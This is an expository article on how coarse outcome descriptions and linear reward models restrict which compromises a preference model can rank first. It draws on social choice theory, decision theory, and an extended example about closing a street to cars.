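# How coarse outcome descriptions limit which compromises a preference model can express

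## Outcomes, features and the ranking a preference model produces

A preference model is a statistical model that scores or ranks outcomes. Researchers fit it to choices or ratings that people have already made, then use it to predict what those people, or others like them, would prefer. An outcome can be nearly anything people disagree about, such as a policy, a division of money or a chatbot's answer. Most preference models describe each outcome as a list of recorded properties, and that list can limit which outcomes the model can rank first, even before anyone has answered a question.

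In AI development, the usual preference model is the reward model, a function that assigns a numerical score to each response to a prompt. Annotators compare two responses and pick the better one. Developers train the reward model to predict these choices, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Political scientists and market researchers use conjoint experiments, in which a respondent chooses one of two or more profiles, say of political candidates. Each profile lists attributes (party, education, region) whose values the researcher has drawn at random. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute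 switches from a reference value to another. If respondents chose 55% of the profiles with a university degree and 48% of those without, the AMCE of a degree would be 7 percentage points, provided the researcher randomised every attribute independently.

A deliberative poll measures opinion before and after discussion. Organisers survey a random sample, send balanced briefing materials, and bring the participants together for a weekend of moderated small-group discussion and questions to competing experts. They then ask the original questions again. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the method in 1988, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports over 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

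### A street and four plans

Suppose a town has to choose among four plans for when to close a street to cars, and the choice affects 100 people.

| Plan | Days without cars | Value to each of 60 residents | Value to each of 40 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All week | 10 | 0 |
| B | None | 0 | 10 |
| C | Weekends only | 7 | 7 |
| D | Two weekdays only | 3 | 2 |

The values are utilities: the higher the number, the better the person likes the plan.

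A compromise is an outcome between opposed demands that each side finds acceptable. *What Makes a Good Compromise?* (Van Parijs, 2012) describes a stricter version, an agreement with mutual concessions in which each party gets less than it feels entitled to but more than it expects without a deal. *Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) takes two people with exactly opposite rankings of three options and calls the option both rank in the middle the compromise. In its example, one partner in a couple prefers Italian food to English and English to Chinese, while the other has the reverse order. Whether they should eat English depends on how much each likes it. On a scale from 0 for the worst restaurant to 1 for the favourite, and with equal weight on both partners, they should choose English only if their two values for it add up to more than 1.

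In the town, the residents demand A and the traders demand B. Plan C gives each group part of what it wants, and both groups rank it second and rate it 7 out of 10. If they had to toss a coin between A and B when they failed to agree, each group could expect only 5, so both gain from settling on C. Plan D also lies between the two demands, but all 100 people prefer C.

This reasoning assumes that a 7 means the same for a resident as for a trader, an assumption that is hard to avoid. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, argue that every theory of compromise needs some comparison of utilities between people, and that putting utilities on the same numerical scale does not provide one. In their example, two Roman consuls both have utilities from 0 to 1, yet moving one consul from 0.8 to 1 lowers the other from about 0.4 to 0. They propose measuring a policy's worth to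 a person by the share of all possible policies that the person does not prefer to it. The compromise is then the policy that makes the smaller of the two consuls' shares as large as possible. This measure needs only each person's ranking of the policies, but it depends on which policies are counted and how much weight each gets.

### From outcomes to features

A feature is a recorded property of an outcome; conjoint researchers call it an attribute. The description map $\phi$ sends each outcome $y$ to its list of feature values $\phi(y)$. If the town records only the number of car-free days per week, then $\phi(A)=7$, $\phi(B)=0$, $\phi(C)=2$ and $\phi(D)=2$. Outcomes with the same feature values form a cell, so this map has three cells, and C and D share one. Counting weekdays and weekend days separately gives $(5,2)$ for A, $(0,0)$ for B, $(0,2)$ for C and $(2,0)$ for D, so each plan has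 its own cell. Granularity is the number of distinctions between outcomes that the description preserves, so the two-feature map is more granular.

A preference model of this kind computes its score from the description alone. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write the reward as $r(y)=g(\phi(y))$ for a fixed prompt, where $g$ turns feature values into a number; outcomes in one cell therefore get one score, whatever people answer. The simplest choice of $g$ is a weighted sum,

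$$r_\theta(y)=\theta_1\phi_1(y)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(y),$$

which is called a linear reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, build their theory on it. Each person in their model has private weights $\theta$ and ranks outcomes by the resulting sums, and the collective ranking must also come from some single set of weights.

In a reward model, the features $\phi(y)$ can be the numbers that a pretrained language model computes for a response just before its final layer. Developers may keep these features fixed and fit only the weights, or continue training the features along with the weights. In a conjoint experiment, the researcher chooses the attributes and has a practical reason to keep the list short. Each added attribute multiplies the number of possible profiles, and *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) notes that this makes it impractical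 to show them all. Six attributes with four values each give 4,096 profiles.

Annotators read the whole response, and the features limit only what the reward model can use, whereas conjoint respondents see only the attribute list and have to guess at the rest.

How much detail an outcome description needs depends partly on which principles people will apply to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example from the economist Amartya Sen, who held that each person should have the final say over some private matters, such as whether they sleep on their left or right side. Nobody can apply that principle to a list of outcomes that leaves out how people sleep. An election ballot doesn't need such detail, but a planner who ranks whole states of society may.

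### From choices to a fitted score

The commonest raw material is the pairwise comparison: a person sees two outcomes and picks the one they prefer. People find this much easier than stating in general terms what makes an outcome good. To get from picks to scores, researchers need an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y')=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

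The left-hand side is the probability that a person picks $y$ over $y'$. It depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probability. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 about 0.73, and a gap of 2 about 0.88. The formula follows if a person's impression of each outcome equals its true value plus a random error, and the errors are drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

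Fitting runs the formula backwards. Given a record of comparisons, in each of which someone preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the researcher looks for the scores that make

$$\sum \log\left(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\right)$$

as small as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty. A pair that the scores put in the right order with a gap of 2 costs about 0.13, a tied pair costs 0.69, and a pair in the wrong order with a gap of 2 costs 2.13. With a linear reward the search is over the weights $\theta$, so a change that improves the fit on one pair usually shifts the scores of other outcomes too.

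Treating disagreement as error suits a single judge who sometimes slips, but it suits the street's residents and traders less well. Suppose all 60 residents pick A over B, all 40 traders pick B over A, and nobody makes a mistake. The pooled share for A is 0.6, and the best-fitting score gap for that pair alone is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. A hundred hesitant people who each chose A six times in ten would produce the same gap. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) object to treating conflicting answers as noisy observations of one shared truth. They argue that where people disagree in their values, fitting a single score is a way of deciding between them.

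### From many people to one ranking

A procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice is an aggregation rule. Social choice theory, the field that compares such rules, goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Write $u_i(y)$ for the utility of outcome $y$ to person $i$, and $n$ for the number of people. Four rules are enough for most questions about compromise:

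- Highest mean utility ranks outcomes by $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(y)$. For a fixed group this gives the same order as the utilitarian sum.
- Highest minimum utility ranks outcomes by $\min_i u_i(y)$, the utility of whoever fares worst. The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle is a relative of this rule.
- Pairwise majority ranks $y$ above $y'$ when more people prefer $y$ to $y'$ than the other way round.
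- Borda count gives an outcome one point each time a person ranks it above another outcome, and adds up the points. With four outcomes, a person's favourite gets 3 points and their least favourite 0.

These rules need different information. The mean makes sense only if a one-point gain is worth the same to everybody, and the minimum makes sense only if we can tell whether one person is worse off than another. Pairwise majority and Borda count use only each person's ranking.

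Head-to-head comparison and Borda count can favour different candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which one candidate beats every rival head to head, though one of those contests ends 11 to 10. The loser of that contest has the higher Borda count, 44 against 38, because all 21 voters rank that candidate above the weakest one. Borda count rewards wide acceptability, which can seem good for finding compromises, though critics say it favours the bland over the distinctive. A developer who fits a single set of Bradley-Terry scores to everybody's answers has in effect picked a voting rule too. Halpern and colleagues show that with complete data and no restriction on the scores, the fitted order is the Borda order.

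Pairwise majority voting may not produce a ranking. If a third of a group prefers X to Y to Z, another third Y to Z to X, and the rest Z to X to Y, then two-thirds majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, because scores always rank options from high to low. Cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked, as in the textbook case of tax rates, where the options can be placed on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

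Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the ranking places it higher. This requirement is much less controversial than the choice between rules. All four rules meet it when applied directly to people's preferences over the outcomes, so none of them would place D above C.

### Few features, few options, few answers

A compromise can go missing from a ranking for three quite different reasons, and the cure for one does nothing for the others.

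The description may have too few features. If the town's model records only the number of car-free days, C and D have the same description, and surveying ten thousand more people will not distinguish them. To do that, the description must also include which days are car-free.

The list of options may be too short. Voters in a referendum between A and B cannot choose C, however much they are told about A and B. In a 2009 deliberative poll on the football stadium in Poznań, one option was for a private operator to run the stadium commercially and leave the surrounding area to the city. Agreement with this option rose from 28% to 48% during the event, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. A questionnaire that offered only the football club and the city's sports agency as managers would have recorded none of that support. For language models, the options are the responses that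 developers happened to sample for a prompt, which are a tiny part of what a model could write.

Each person may also have given too few answers. Suppose the town offers all four plans and describes them fully, but asks each person to compare just one pair. It then learns what share of people prefer A to B, but not how strongly they prefer it, or whether the people who want A could live with C. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two outcomes from one that is evenly split into strongly opposed camps. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. Full rankings provide even more information, but they become harder for people to produce as the number of options grows.

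## When two outcomes share one description

Take two outcomes $y$ and $y'$ with the same feature values, so that $\phi(y)=\phi(y')$. A preference model that computes its score from those values gives

$$r(y)=g(\phi(y))=g(\phi(y'))=r(y').$$

The middle step holds because $g$ is a function, and a function has only one output for each input. The proof uses no other property of $g$. The score is therefore constant on each cell whether a developer fitted $g$ to a million comparisons or wrote it by hand, and whether the aggregation rule behind it favours the average person or the worst off.

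So if $r(y)>r(y')$, then $\phi(y)\neq\phi(y')$. A model can therefore rank a compromise above a rival outcome only if the two differ in at least one feature.

Fitting a separate model to each person doesn't solve this problem. If person $i$'s modelled utility is $g_i(\phi(y))$, then each person's modelled utility is the same for $y$ and $y'$, and an aggregation rule that uses those utilities has no basis for ranking one above the other. In the street example, all 100 people prefer C to D, but the two plans share one description, so no rule can take that preference into account and even Pareto optimality fails.

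Exact ties are common when outcomes have six recorded attributes and rare when a reward model describes each response with thousands of numbers. But there is a graded version of the same limit. For a linear reward,

$$|r(y)-r(y')|\le \lVert\theta\rVert\,\lVert\phi(y)-\phi(y')\rVert,$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. Two responses with nearly the same features get nearly the same score unless the weights are large, and large weights also magnify differences that nobody cares about.

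A model needs a feature that separates two plans to rank one above the other, but that feature may be irrelevant to which plan is better. Suppose the town also records the colour of the leaflet that announced each plan, green for C and yellow for D. A model could put C above D by rewarding green, but it would then overrate the next plan announced on a green leaflet.

### The street with one feature

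With car-free days per week as the only feature, C and D share a cell. Suppose that they turn up equally often in the data and that the model gives their cell the average of their values. The cell is then worth $(7+3)/2=5$ to each resident and $(7+2)/2=4.5$ to each trader, and its mean utility is

$$0.6\times 5+0.4\times 4.5=4.8.$$

Plan A has a mean of 6.0, so a town that maximises mean utility would close the street all week. C on its own has a mean of 7.0, the highest of the four plans, but it shares a description with D, whose mean of 2.6 lowers the average for that description.

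How much damage the merger does depends on the aggregation rule:

| Rule | Winner among four separate plans | Winner when C and D share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean utility | C (7.0, against 6.0 for A) | A (6.0, against 4.8 for the cell) |
| Highest minimum utility | C (7, against 2 for D) | The cell (4.5, against 0 for A and B) |
| Borda count | C (200 points, against 180 for A) | A (120 points, against 100 for the cell) |
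| Pairwise majority | A (60 to 40 against each rival) | A (60 to 40 against each rival) |

Pairwise majority has the same top choice under either description, because the 60 residents outvote the traders. The highest-minimum rule still selects the cell that contains the compromise, but the town then has to pick specific days, and the score is the same for every option in the cell. If the town picks two weekdays, it implements D, which gives the groups 3 and 2 instead of the compromise's 7 and 7.

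When two responses have equal rewards, the training method determines by default how often a language model produces each. The usual method penalises the model for drifting from its starting version, so at the optimum the two responses keep the ratio of probabilities they had before training. If the starting model produced the worse response nine times as often as the better one, the trained model will too.

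The figure of 4.8 also depends on an assumption that has nothing to do with anybody's opinions, namely that C and D appear equally often. Let $w$ be the share of C among the two-day plans in the data. The cell's mean utility is then

$$7w+2.6(1-w)=2.6+4.4w.$$

The two-day cell ranks above A (6.0) only if C makes up more than about 77% of the two-day plans, and it ranks below B (4.0) if C makes up less than about 32%. The same 100 people, with the same preferences, can therefore rank the cell first, second or last, depending on C's share.

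Choices between pairs depend on sampling in a similar way. Write $\bar p(y,y')$ for the average probability that people pick $y$ over $y'$. Dong and colleagues show that, after merging, the quantity a reward model can try to match is

$$\tilde p_\phi(y,y')=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar p(y_0,y_0')\;\big|\;\phi(y_0)=\phi(y),\ \phi(y_0')=\phi(y')\big],$$

where $y_0$ and $y_0'$ are independent draws from the distribution of sampled responses. In words, the model sees an average over all the pairs that look the same to it, and common pairs count for more. If people on the street choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with their utilities as scores, C wins about 43% of its comparisons with A, and D wins about 35%. With equal sampling the cell wins 39%; if nine in ten of the two-day plans are C, it wins 42%. Between C and D themselves the model can only predict 50%, although about 99% of the answers favour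 C. The information lost in this averaging makes up one of two terms into which Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents have no sample of plans to average over, so the weights come from their guesses. Someone who reads "two car-free days a week" has to guess which days are meant, which is one way that masking arises. Different groups may guess differently, and that can produce a quite different error.

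### Agreement that a finer description dissolves

A coarse description can hide a preference that everyone shares, as with C and D, or make people appear to share one when they don't. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses the term spurious unanimity for cases in which people have the same preference for different reasons.

In Mongin's main example, a poor country with old crafts and traditions shares a river border with a richer neighbour that is modernising fast. An international organisation will build a bridge as soon as the people of the poor country agree. Some of them want the bridge because they expect a flood of goods, people and techniques to sweep away a backward way of life. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra traffic, which will make life more convenient without disturbing that way of life. Everyone prefers the bridge, but he argues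 that the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a case for funding it.

Here, "a bridge" describes two different outcomes, a bridge with an influx and a bridge without one. People asked about each outcome separately would disagree. Something similar could happen on the street if both groups backed "a one-month trial", the residents because they expect it to become permanent and the traders because they expect it to fail and end the matter.

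Mongin also gives the case in algebra. Let act $a$ lead to consequence $c$ if some event $E$ happens and to $c'$ if it doesn't, and let act $b$ do the reverse. A person with probabilities $P$ and utilities $U$ who maximises expected utility prefers $a$ to $b$ exactly when

$$\big(P(E)-P(\text{not }E)\big)\big(U(c)-U(c')\big)>0.$$

Suppose one person gives $E$ a probability of 0.8 and values $c$ at 1 and $c'$ at 0. Another gives $E$ a probability of 0.2 and values $c$ at 0 and $c'$ at 1. Both factors are positive for the first person and negative for the second, so the product is positive for both. Each expects 0.8 from $a$ and 0.2 from $b$. But if they shared a single probability for $E$, whatever it was, they could not both prefer $a$. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, two people with different probabilities and opposite preferences over some pair of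 consequences will agree spuriously about infinitely many pairs of acts. His obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

Mongin argues that whoever decides for the group shouldn't rely on such agreement, because they need reasons for ranking one option above another, and a bare preference isn't a reason. The only other thing the Pareto principle could supply is people's own reasons, and these conflict. Mongin concludes only that unanimity doesn't settle whether the bridge is a good idea.

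Mongin extends the argument to a case without uncertainty. Everyone now knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. A group of "cynics" welcomes the end of tradition but would rather the poor stayed as they are, since better-off people make more political demands. A group of "sentimentalists" wants the convenience but regrets the loss of tradition. Suppose the cynics give the end of tradition a weight of 3 and the convenience a weight of −1, and the sentimentalists do the reverse. The bridge then gets a total score of 2 from both groups. Mongin compares this to the economist Kelvin Lancaster's theory of consumers, in which people want the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves.

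In this version, everyone still prefers the bridge after reading the full list of effects, but the finer description shows how little their agreement would carry over to another project. The cynics would score a plan that brought the convenience and spared the traditions at −1, and the sentimentalists would score it at 3. A model trained only on bridges that have both effects could not predict this split.

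Mongin thinks the decision-maker should disregard unanimity here too, but this is harder to accept. Nobody in the example is mistaken, and refusing to build the bridge would leave both groups with an outcome they like less. In many compromises, people agree for different reasons. Residents may accept plan C because it has two days without cars, and traders because it has five days with them, but this doesn't make it a worse plan. There is more reason for caution when the bridge's effects are uncertain, because at least one group is likely to be disappointed.

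### How fine should a description be?

Recording every detail would avoid the errors caused by merging outcomes, but the statistician Leonard Savage rejected this remedy as impractical. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972) sets out the theory on which Mongin's algebra draws, in which a rational person assigns probabilities to possible states of the world and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Ideally, the description of a state leaves out nothing relevant. In practice, Savage writes, nobody could plan even a picnic or play a game of chess by considering every possible policy in that much detail, so people confine their attention to "small worlds".

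A small world ignores some distinctions between states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen needs two states, rotten and not rotten, and each covers $2^{11}=2{,}048$ states of the whole dozen. The larger world does no harm in principle, but the smaller one is much easier to work with.

Savage knew that consequences get simplified as well. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The convertible is more fragile, which will be worth accepting only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and Jones will regret buying either car if illness in the family causes a financial emergency. So a sure consequence in the small world is an uncertain prospect in the full description. "Two car-free days" is likewise a gamble between C and D.

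Savage then asked when a small world gives the same answers as the full one. Suppose an observer works out how likely Jones thinks an event $B$ is by watching which bets Jones takes, where the better prize is $h$ and the worse is $g$. The probability that the observer will infer is

$$Q(B)=\frac{\mathbb{E}(h-g\mid B)\,P(B)}{\mathbb{E}(h-g)},$$

which equals Jones's real probability $P(B)$ only if the advantage of $h$ over $g$ is the same on average whether or not $B$ happens. Let $B$ be a warm summer, to which Jones gives a probability of 0.5, and let the prizes be a convertible and nothing. If the convertible is worth 3 in a warm summer and 1 in a cold one, then $Q(B)=1.5/2=0.75$. Jones bets like someone who is 75% sure of good weather. The problem does not arise with numbers drawn from a drum, because they make no difference to how much anyone enjoys a car.

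A small world can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still fail this condition. Savage thought such a world was unlikely to mislead anyone, but he found no practical way to test for one and called this "ground for caution".

Savage admits that this leaves the choice of small world to judgment and experience. That may be good enough for Jones, who knows what matters to Jones. It is less satisfactory when a survey designer chooses the description for thousands of other people, who may disagree about what can be left out. Shafer (1986) goes further in *Savage Revisited*, arguing that because people construct small worlds, an expected-utility analysis within one is only an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game of pure chance, and that the analogy may or may not be convincing.

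According to the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James*, the philosopher James Joyce later reworked the theory so that an option's expected utility is the same however one divides up the states. This makes coarse descriptions less of a problem, because a summary is then enough to calculate expected utility. In the street example, 4.8 is the right value for the two-day plan if a coin toss will decide between C and D. But the town can choose the days itself, so it has no reason to accept the gamble.

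The philosopher John Broome tried to supply the missing criterion in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences run in a circle, so no score can represent them. Maurice replies that staying at home is not one outcome but two: turning down a mountain looks cowardly, whereas turning down Rome doesn't. With four outcomes, the preferences form a consistent ranking:

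home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

Broome worried that this defence always works. If any difference is enough to make two outcomes, then anyone accused of inconsistency can answer the charge by splitting an outcome in two, and the requirement of consistency rules out no preferences. He therefore proposed to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, people may split outcomes as finely as they like, but must be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless some difference justifies a preference.

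Broome's principle gives sensible results for the street. It is rational to care whether the street closes at weekends or on weekdays, so C and D should have different descriptions. The colour of the leaflet gives nobody a reason to prefer either plan, so the town can leave it out of the descriptions.

Broome's principle requires somebody to decide which preferences are rational before anyone has expressed one. Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that reason only requires preferences to be consistent with one another, so no preference is irrational by itself. Broome accepts that his principle conflicts with this view, but he considers that a problem for the Humeans. The principle also creates a practical problem for preference models. If a designer drops a feature because it gives no good reason to prefer one outcome to another, people who do care about it can't express that preference,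 however many questions they answer.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, raise a different objection, using an example from Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes the middle-sized piece of cake from a plate of three, but takes the smallest piece when the largest is missing. No score that depends only on size fits both choices, because it would have to rank the middle piece both above and below the small one. Describing the pieces as "largest", "second largest" and so on, or listing what each choice leaves for others, removes the contradiction. But if the descriptions list what is left, the two plates have no options in common, so the rule that the guest seemed to break no longer applies to these choices.

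Baccelli and Mongin call this kind of rescue logically trivial, and they argue that principles like Broome's don't fix the problem because they take each redescription as given. They instead develop the redescription into a proper theory, such as a theory of regret, and test whether it still protects the axiom. They try this on three well-known puzzles, and the redescription comes close to passing in only one. In a comment on their paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he would prefer to keep detailed outcomes and the simple expected-utility rule and restrict the utility function, but he allows that coarser outcomes may be more convenient for some purposes.

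The triviality also matters for prediction. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" have nothing in common, Maurice's choice in one case is no evidence about his choice in the other. A preference model can predict new choices only because it treats different outcomes as alike in some respect.

The philosopher James Dreier, in a reply to Broome that Mamou also discusses, proposes a less demanding criterion, which is whether Maurice actually cares what the alternative to staying at home was. If so, the distinction stands; if Maurice hadn't noticed it or doesn't care, the preferences are irrational after all. Mamou doubts that Dreier's test, which relies on imaginary choices such as mountaineering against "home instead of Rome", always identifies what people care about. Still, a town can ask its residents and traders which differences they care about before it settles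 on a list of features, and they would presumably mention weekends at once. Their answers may not keep the list short, because among 100 people somebody will care about almost any difference. Each feature the town adds spreads the same number of answers over more cells.

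## Why a linear score cannot put some middle options first

A compromise can have a description that no other outcome shares and still never come first. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three outcomes, a, b and c, and a single feature whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward with weight $\theta$ scores them 0, $\theta$ and $2\theta$. If $\theta$ is positive the ranking is c, b, a, and if it is negative the ranking is a, b, c, so b is in the middle either way. No weight produces any of the other four of the six possible rankings.

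The same thing happens whenever the features of some outcome $y^*$ are a weighted average of the features of other outcomes:

$$\phi(y^*)=\sum_j \lambda_j\,\phi(y_j),\qquad \lambda_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j\lambda_j=1.$$

A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features, so it carries the average over to the scores:

$$r_\theta(y^*)=\sum_j\lambda_j\,r_\theta(y_j)\le\max_j r_\theta(y_j).$$

The score of $y^*$ is a weighted average of other outcomes' scores, so it can't exceed the largest of them. At best, $y^*$ ties for first place with every outcome that has a positive $\lambda_j$. This holds for all weights $\theta$, so more data doesn't help.

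With two features, one can check on paper whether any weights put an outcome $y^*$ strictly first. One plots each outcome as a point and imagines a rubber band stretched around all the points except $y^*$. The band encloses the convex hull of those points. Some weights put $y^*$ strictly first if it lies outside the hull, but none do if it lies inside or on the boundary. The same test works for any number of features.

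People may like the excluded outcome a good deal. Ge and colleagues construct a case with three people, three features and seven outcomes. Six of the outcomes are extremes, with a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the other two. The seventh has a value of ¼ on all three. Each person cares mainly about a different feature; suppose their weights are (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1). Each person's favourite is a different extreme, and everyone's second choice is the middle outcome. The middle outcome beats every rival by at least two votes to one. It also has the highest Borda count (15 points, against 14 for the runner-up) and the highest minimum utility (0.325, against 0.2). But a linear reward gives it a score of $(\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3)/4$, which is always less than the score of the best extreme, the largest of $|\theta_1|$, $|\theta_2|$ and $|\theta_3|$. Of the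 four rules introduced earlier, only highest mean utility selects an extreme here, by 0.467 to 0.325.

How often this happens depends on the number of features per outcome. Nasipuri and colleagues show that with $d$ features and at most $d+1$ outcomes, every ranking is available, provided the points have no special alignment (no three on a line, for instance). With more outcomes, most rankings are unavailable. A similar limit applies to language models, which choose the next word by scoring each word in the vocabulary with a weighted sum. A word can never score highest if its weights lie inside the convex hull of the other words' weights, and *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) reports that such words are rare. Outcomes that can never rank first may also be rare for reward models with thousands of features, but a short list of numerical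 features leaves far more outcomes in the middle.

### Four descriptions of the street

If the town records only the number of car-free days per week, plan A has the value 7, B has 0, and C and D both have 2. Since $2=\tfrac27\times 7+\tfrac57\times 0$, a linear reward can put only A or B first. It can express a preference for more car-free days or for fewer, but not for about two a week.

Adding a squared term lets a middle option come first. The reward $\theta_1x+\theta_2x^2$, where $x$ is the number of days, is still a weighted sum, but of two features. With weights of 8 and −1, it peaks at four days, and the two-day cell comes first with 12 points. The points $(x,x^2)$ lie on a parabola, so none of them is a weighted average of the others, and every number of days can come first under some weights. Treating "two days" as a category with its own weight, as an AMCE does, has the same effect.

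The squared term still can't separate C from D, because both have the values 2 and 4. It also doesn't ensure that the cell will rank first. The cell's mean utility was 4.8 when C and D were equally common, so a town that fits the curve to mean utilities will rank A first.

Counting weekdays and weekend days separately solves both problems:

| Plan | Days (weight 1) | Days and days squared (8, −1) | Weekdays and weekend days (−1, 1) | Weekdays and weekend days (−1, 3) |
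|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | −3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 12 | −2 | −2 |

Weights of −1 for a weekday and 1 for a weekend day put C first. Raising the weekend weight to 3 gives the order C, A, B, D, which is also the order of the plans' mean utilities.

A linear score on these two features can still produce only 10 of the 24 possible rankings of the four plans. Plan A is C plus five weekdays of closure, and D is B plus two. If the weight on weekday closures is positive, A must rank above C and D above B; if it is negative, both orders reverse. The town might think that closing all week is better than closing only at weekends, but that closing on two weekdays is worse than doing nothing. No weights on these two features can produce both preferences.

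### Available rankings that the loss does not select

Even when a linear score can produce a ranking, the fitting procedure may choose a different one. Ge and colleagues study this in linear social choice, their model of people with private weights. They call a ranking feasible if a single set of weights can produce it, and they ask whether an aggregation rule that returns only feasible rankings can satisfy both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return a feasible ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists.

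They prove that fitting the weights by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, or any other loss in a broad class of convex functions, can violate both requirements even if everybody supplies a complete ranking. Their counterexample has six outcomes in three close pairs. A majority and a minority rank the outcomes in opposite ways, except that within one close pair everyone prefers the same outcome. The weights that best fit the large disagreements get this small, unanimous comparison wrong, although a linear score could have produced the majority's own ranking, which gets it right.

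This failure has a different cause from the one in the three-point example, where no weights could put b first, so changing the loss function would make no difference. Suitable weights exist here, but other weights give a lower loss. The restriction to a few features still contributes, because a Bradley-Terry fit with unrestricted scores gives the Borda order, which always respects unanimity.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the mechanism in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with a single person and three outcomes. In a version with numbers, X has features (1, 0), Y has (0, 0) and Z has (−0.1, 0.1). The person's own weights are 0.5 and 1, which give X a score of 0.5, Z 0.05 and Y 0. We then fit a reward to the three comparisons, requiring the weight vector to have length 1. X is far from both of the others, so two of the three penalties depend almost entirely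 on the first weight. The penalty for the comparison between Y and Z stays between 0.62 and 0.77 whatever the weights. The total is smallest, at about 1.34, with weights of roughly 0.998 and 0.055. These weights rank Y above Z, because a large first weight lowers the penalties for the two distant comparisons by more than it raises the penalty for the close one. Any weights that rank Z above Y give a total of at least 1.49.

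Disagreement between people keeps the weight vector short even without an explicit limit on its length. For a disputed pair with a score gap of $x$, the loss contains both $\log(1+e^{-x})$ and $\log(1+e^{x})$, so a large gap in either direction increases the loss. Because the weights stay small, fitting one comparison better can mean fitting another worse. Comparisons that are common, or that involve outcomes far apart in feature space, have more influence on the weights.

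Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to methods that train a model on written principles. They treat each principle as a voter, so if the reward violates Pareto optimality, one response can be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward.

They show that Pareto optimality and majority consistency can both fail even when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their counterexample for degree $k$ uses three voters and $k(k+1)+2$ outcomes, or eight outcomes for a quadratic. Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters, and they conjecture that deeper networks and transformers have the same weakness. Adding a squared term therefore lets a middle number of days come first, but it doesn't guarantee that the fitted reward will respect even unanimous preferences.

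Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Each comparison has a direction in feature space, which determines who prefers which outcome, and a length, which affects how much it counts in the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, and at least two voters' weights point in different directions. Under these conditions, turning the fitted weights towards one voter's weights always lowers that voter's share of the loss. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, turning them towards every voter's weights at once would be possible and would lower the total loss, so they could not have been the best fit.

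Both conditions are demanding. If lengths vary, Pareto optimality can fail even with evenly spread directions. Developers can rescale the lengths, but they may have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones to even out the directions. Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. Suppose a share $p$ of the voters have one set of weights and the rest have another. Majority consistency requires the result to jump from the first set to the second as $p$ falls below one half, but in many applications people may prefer something in between. This is a strong reason for anyone looking for compromises not to insist on majority consistency.

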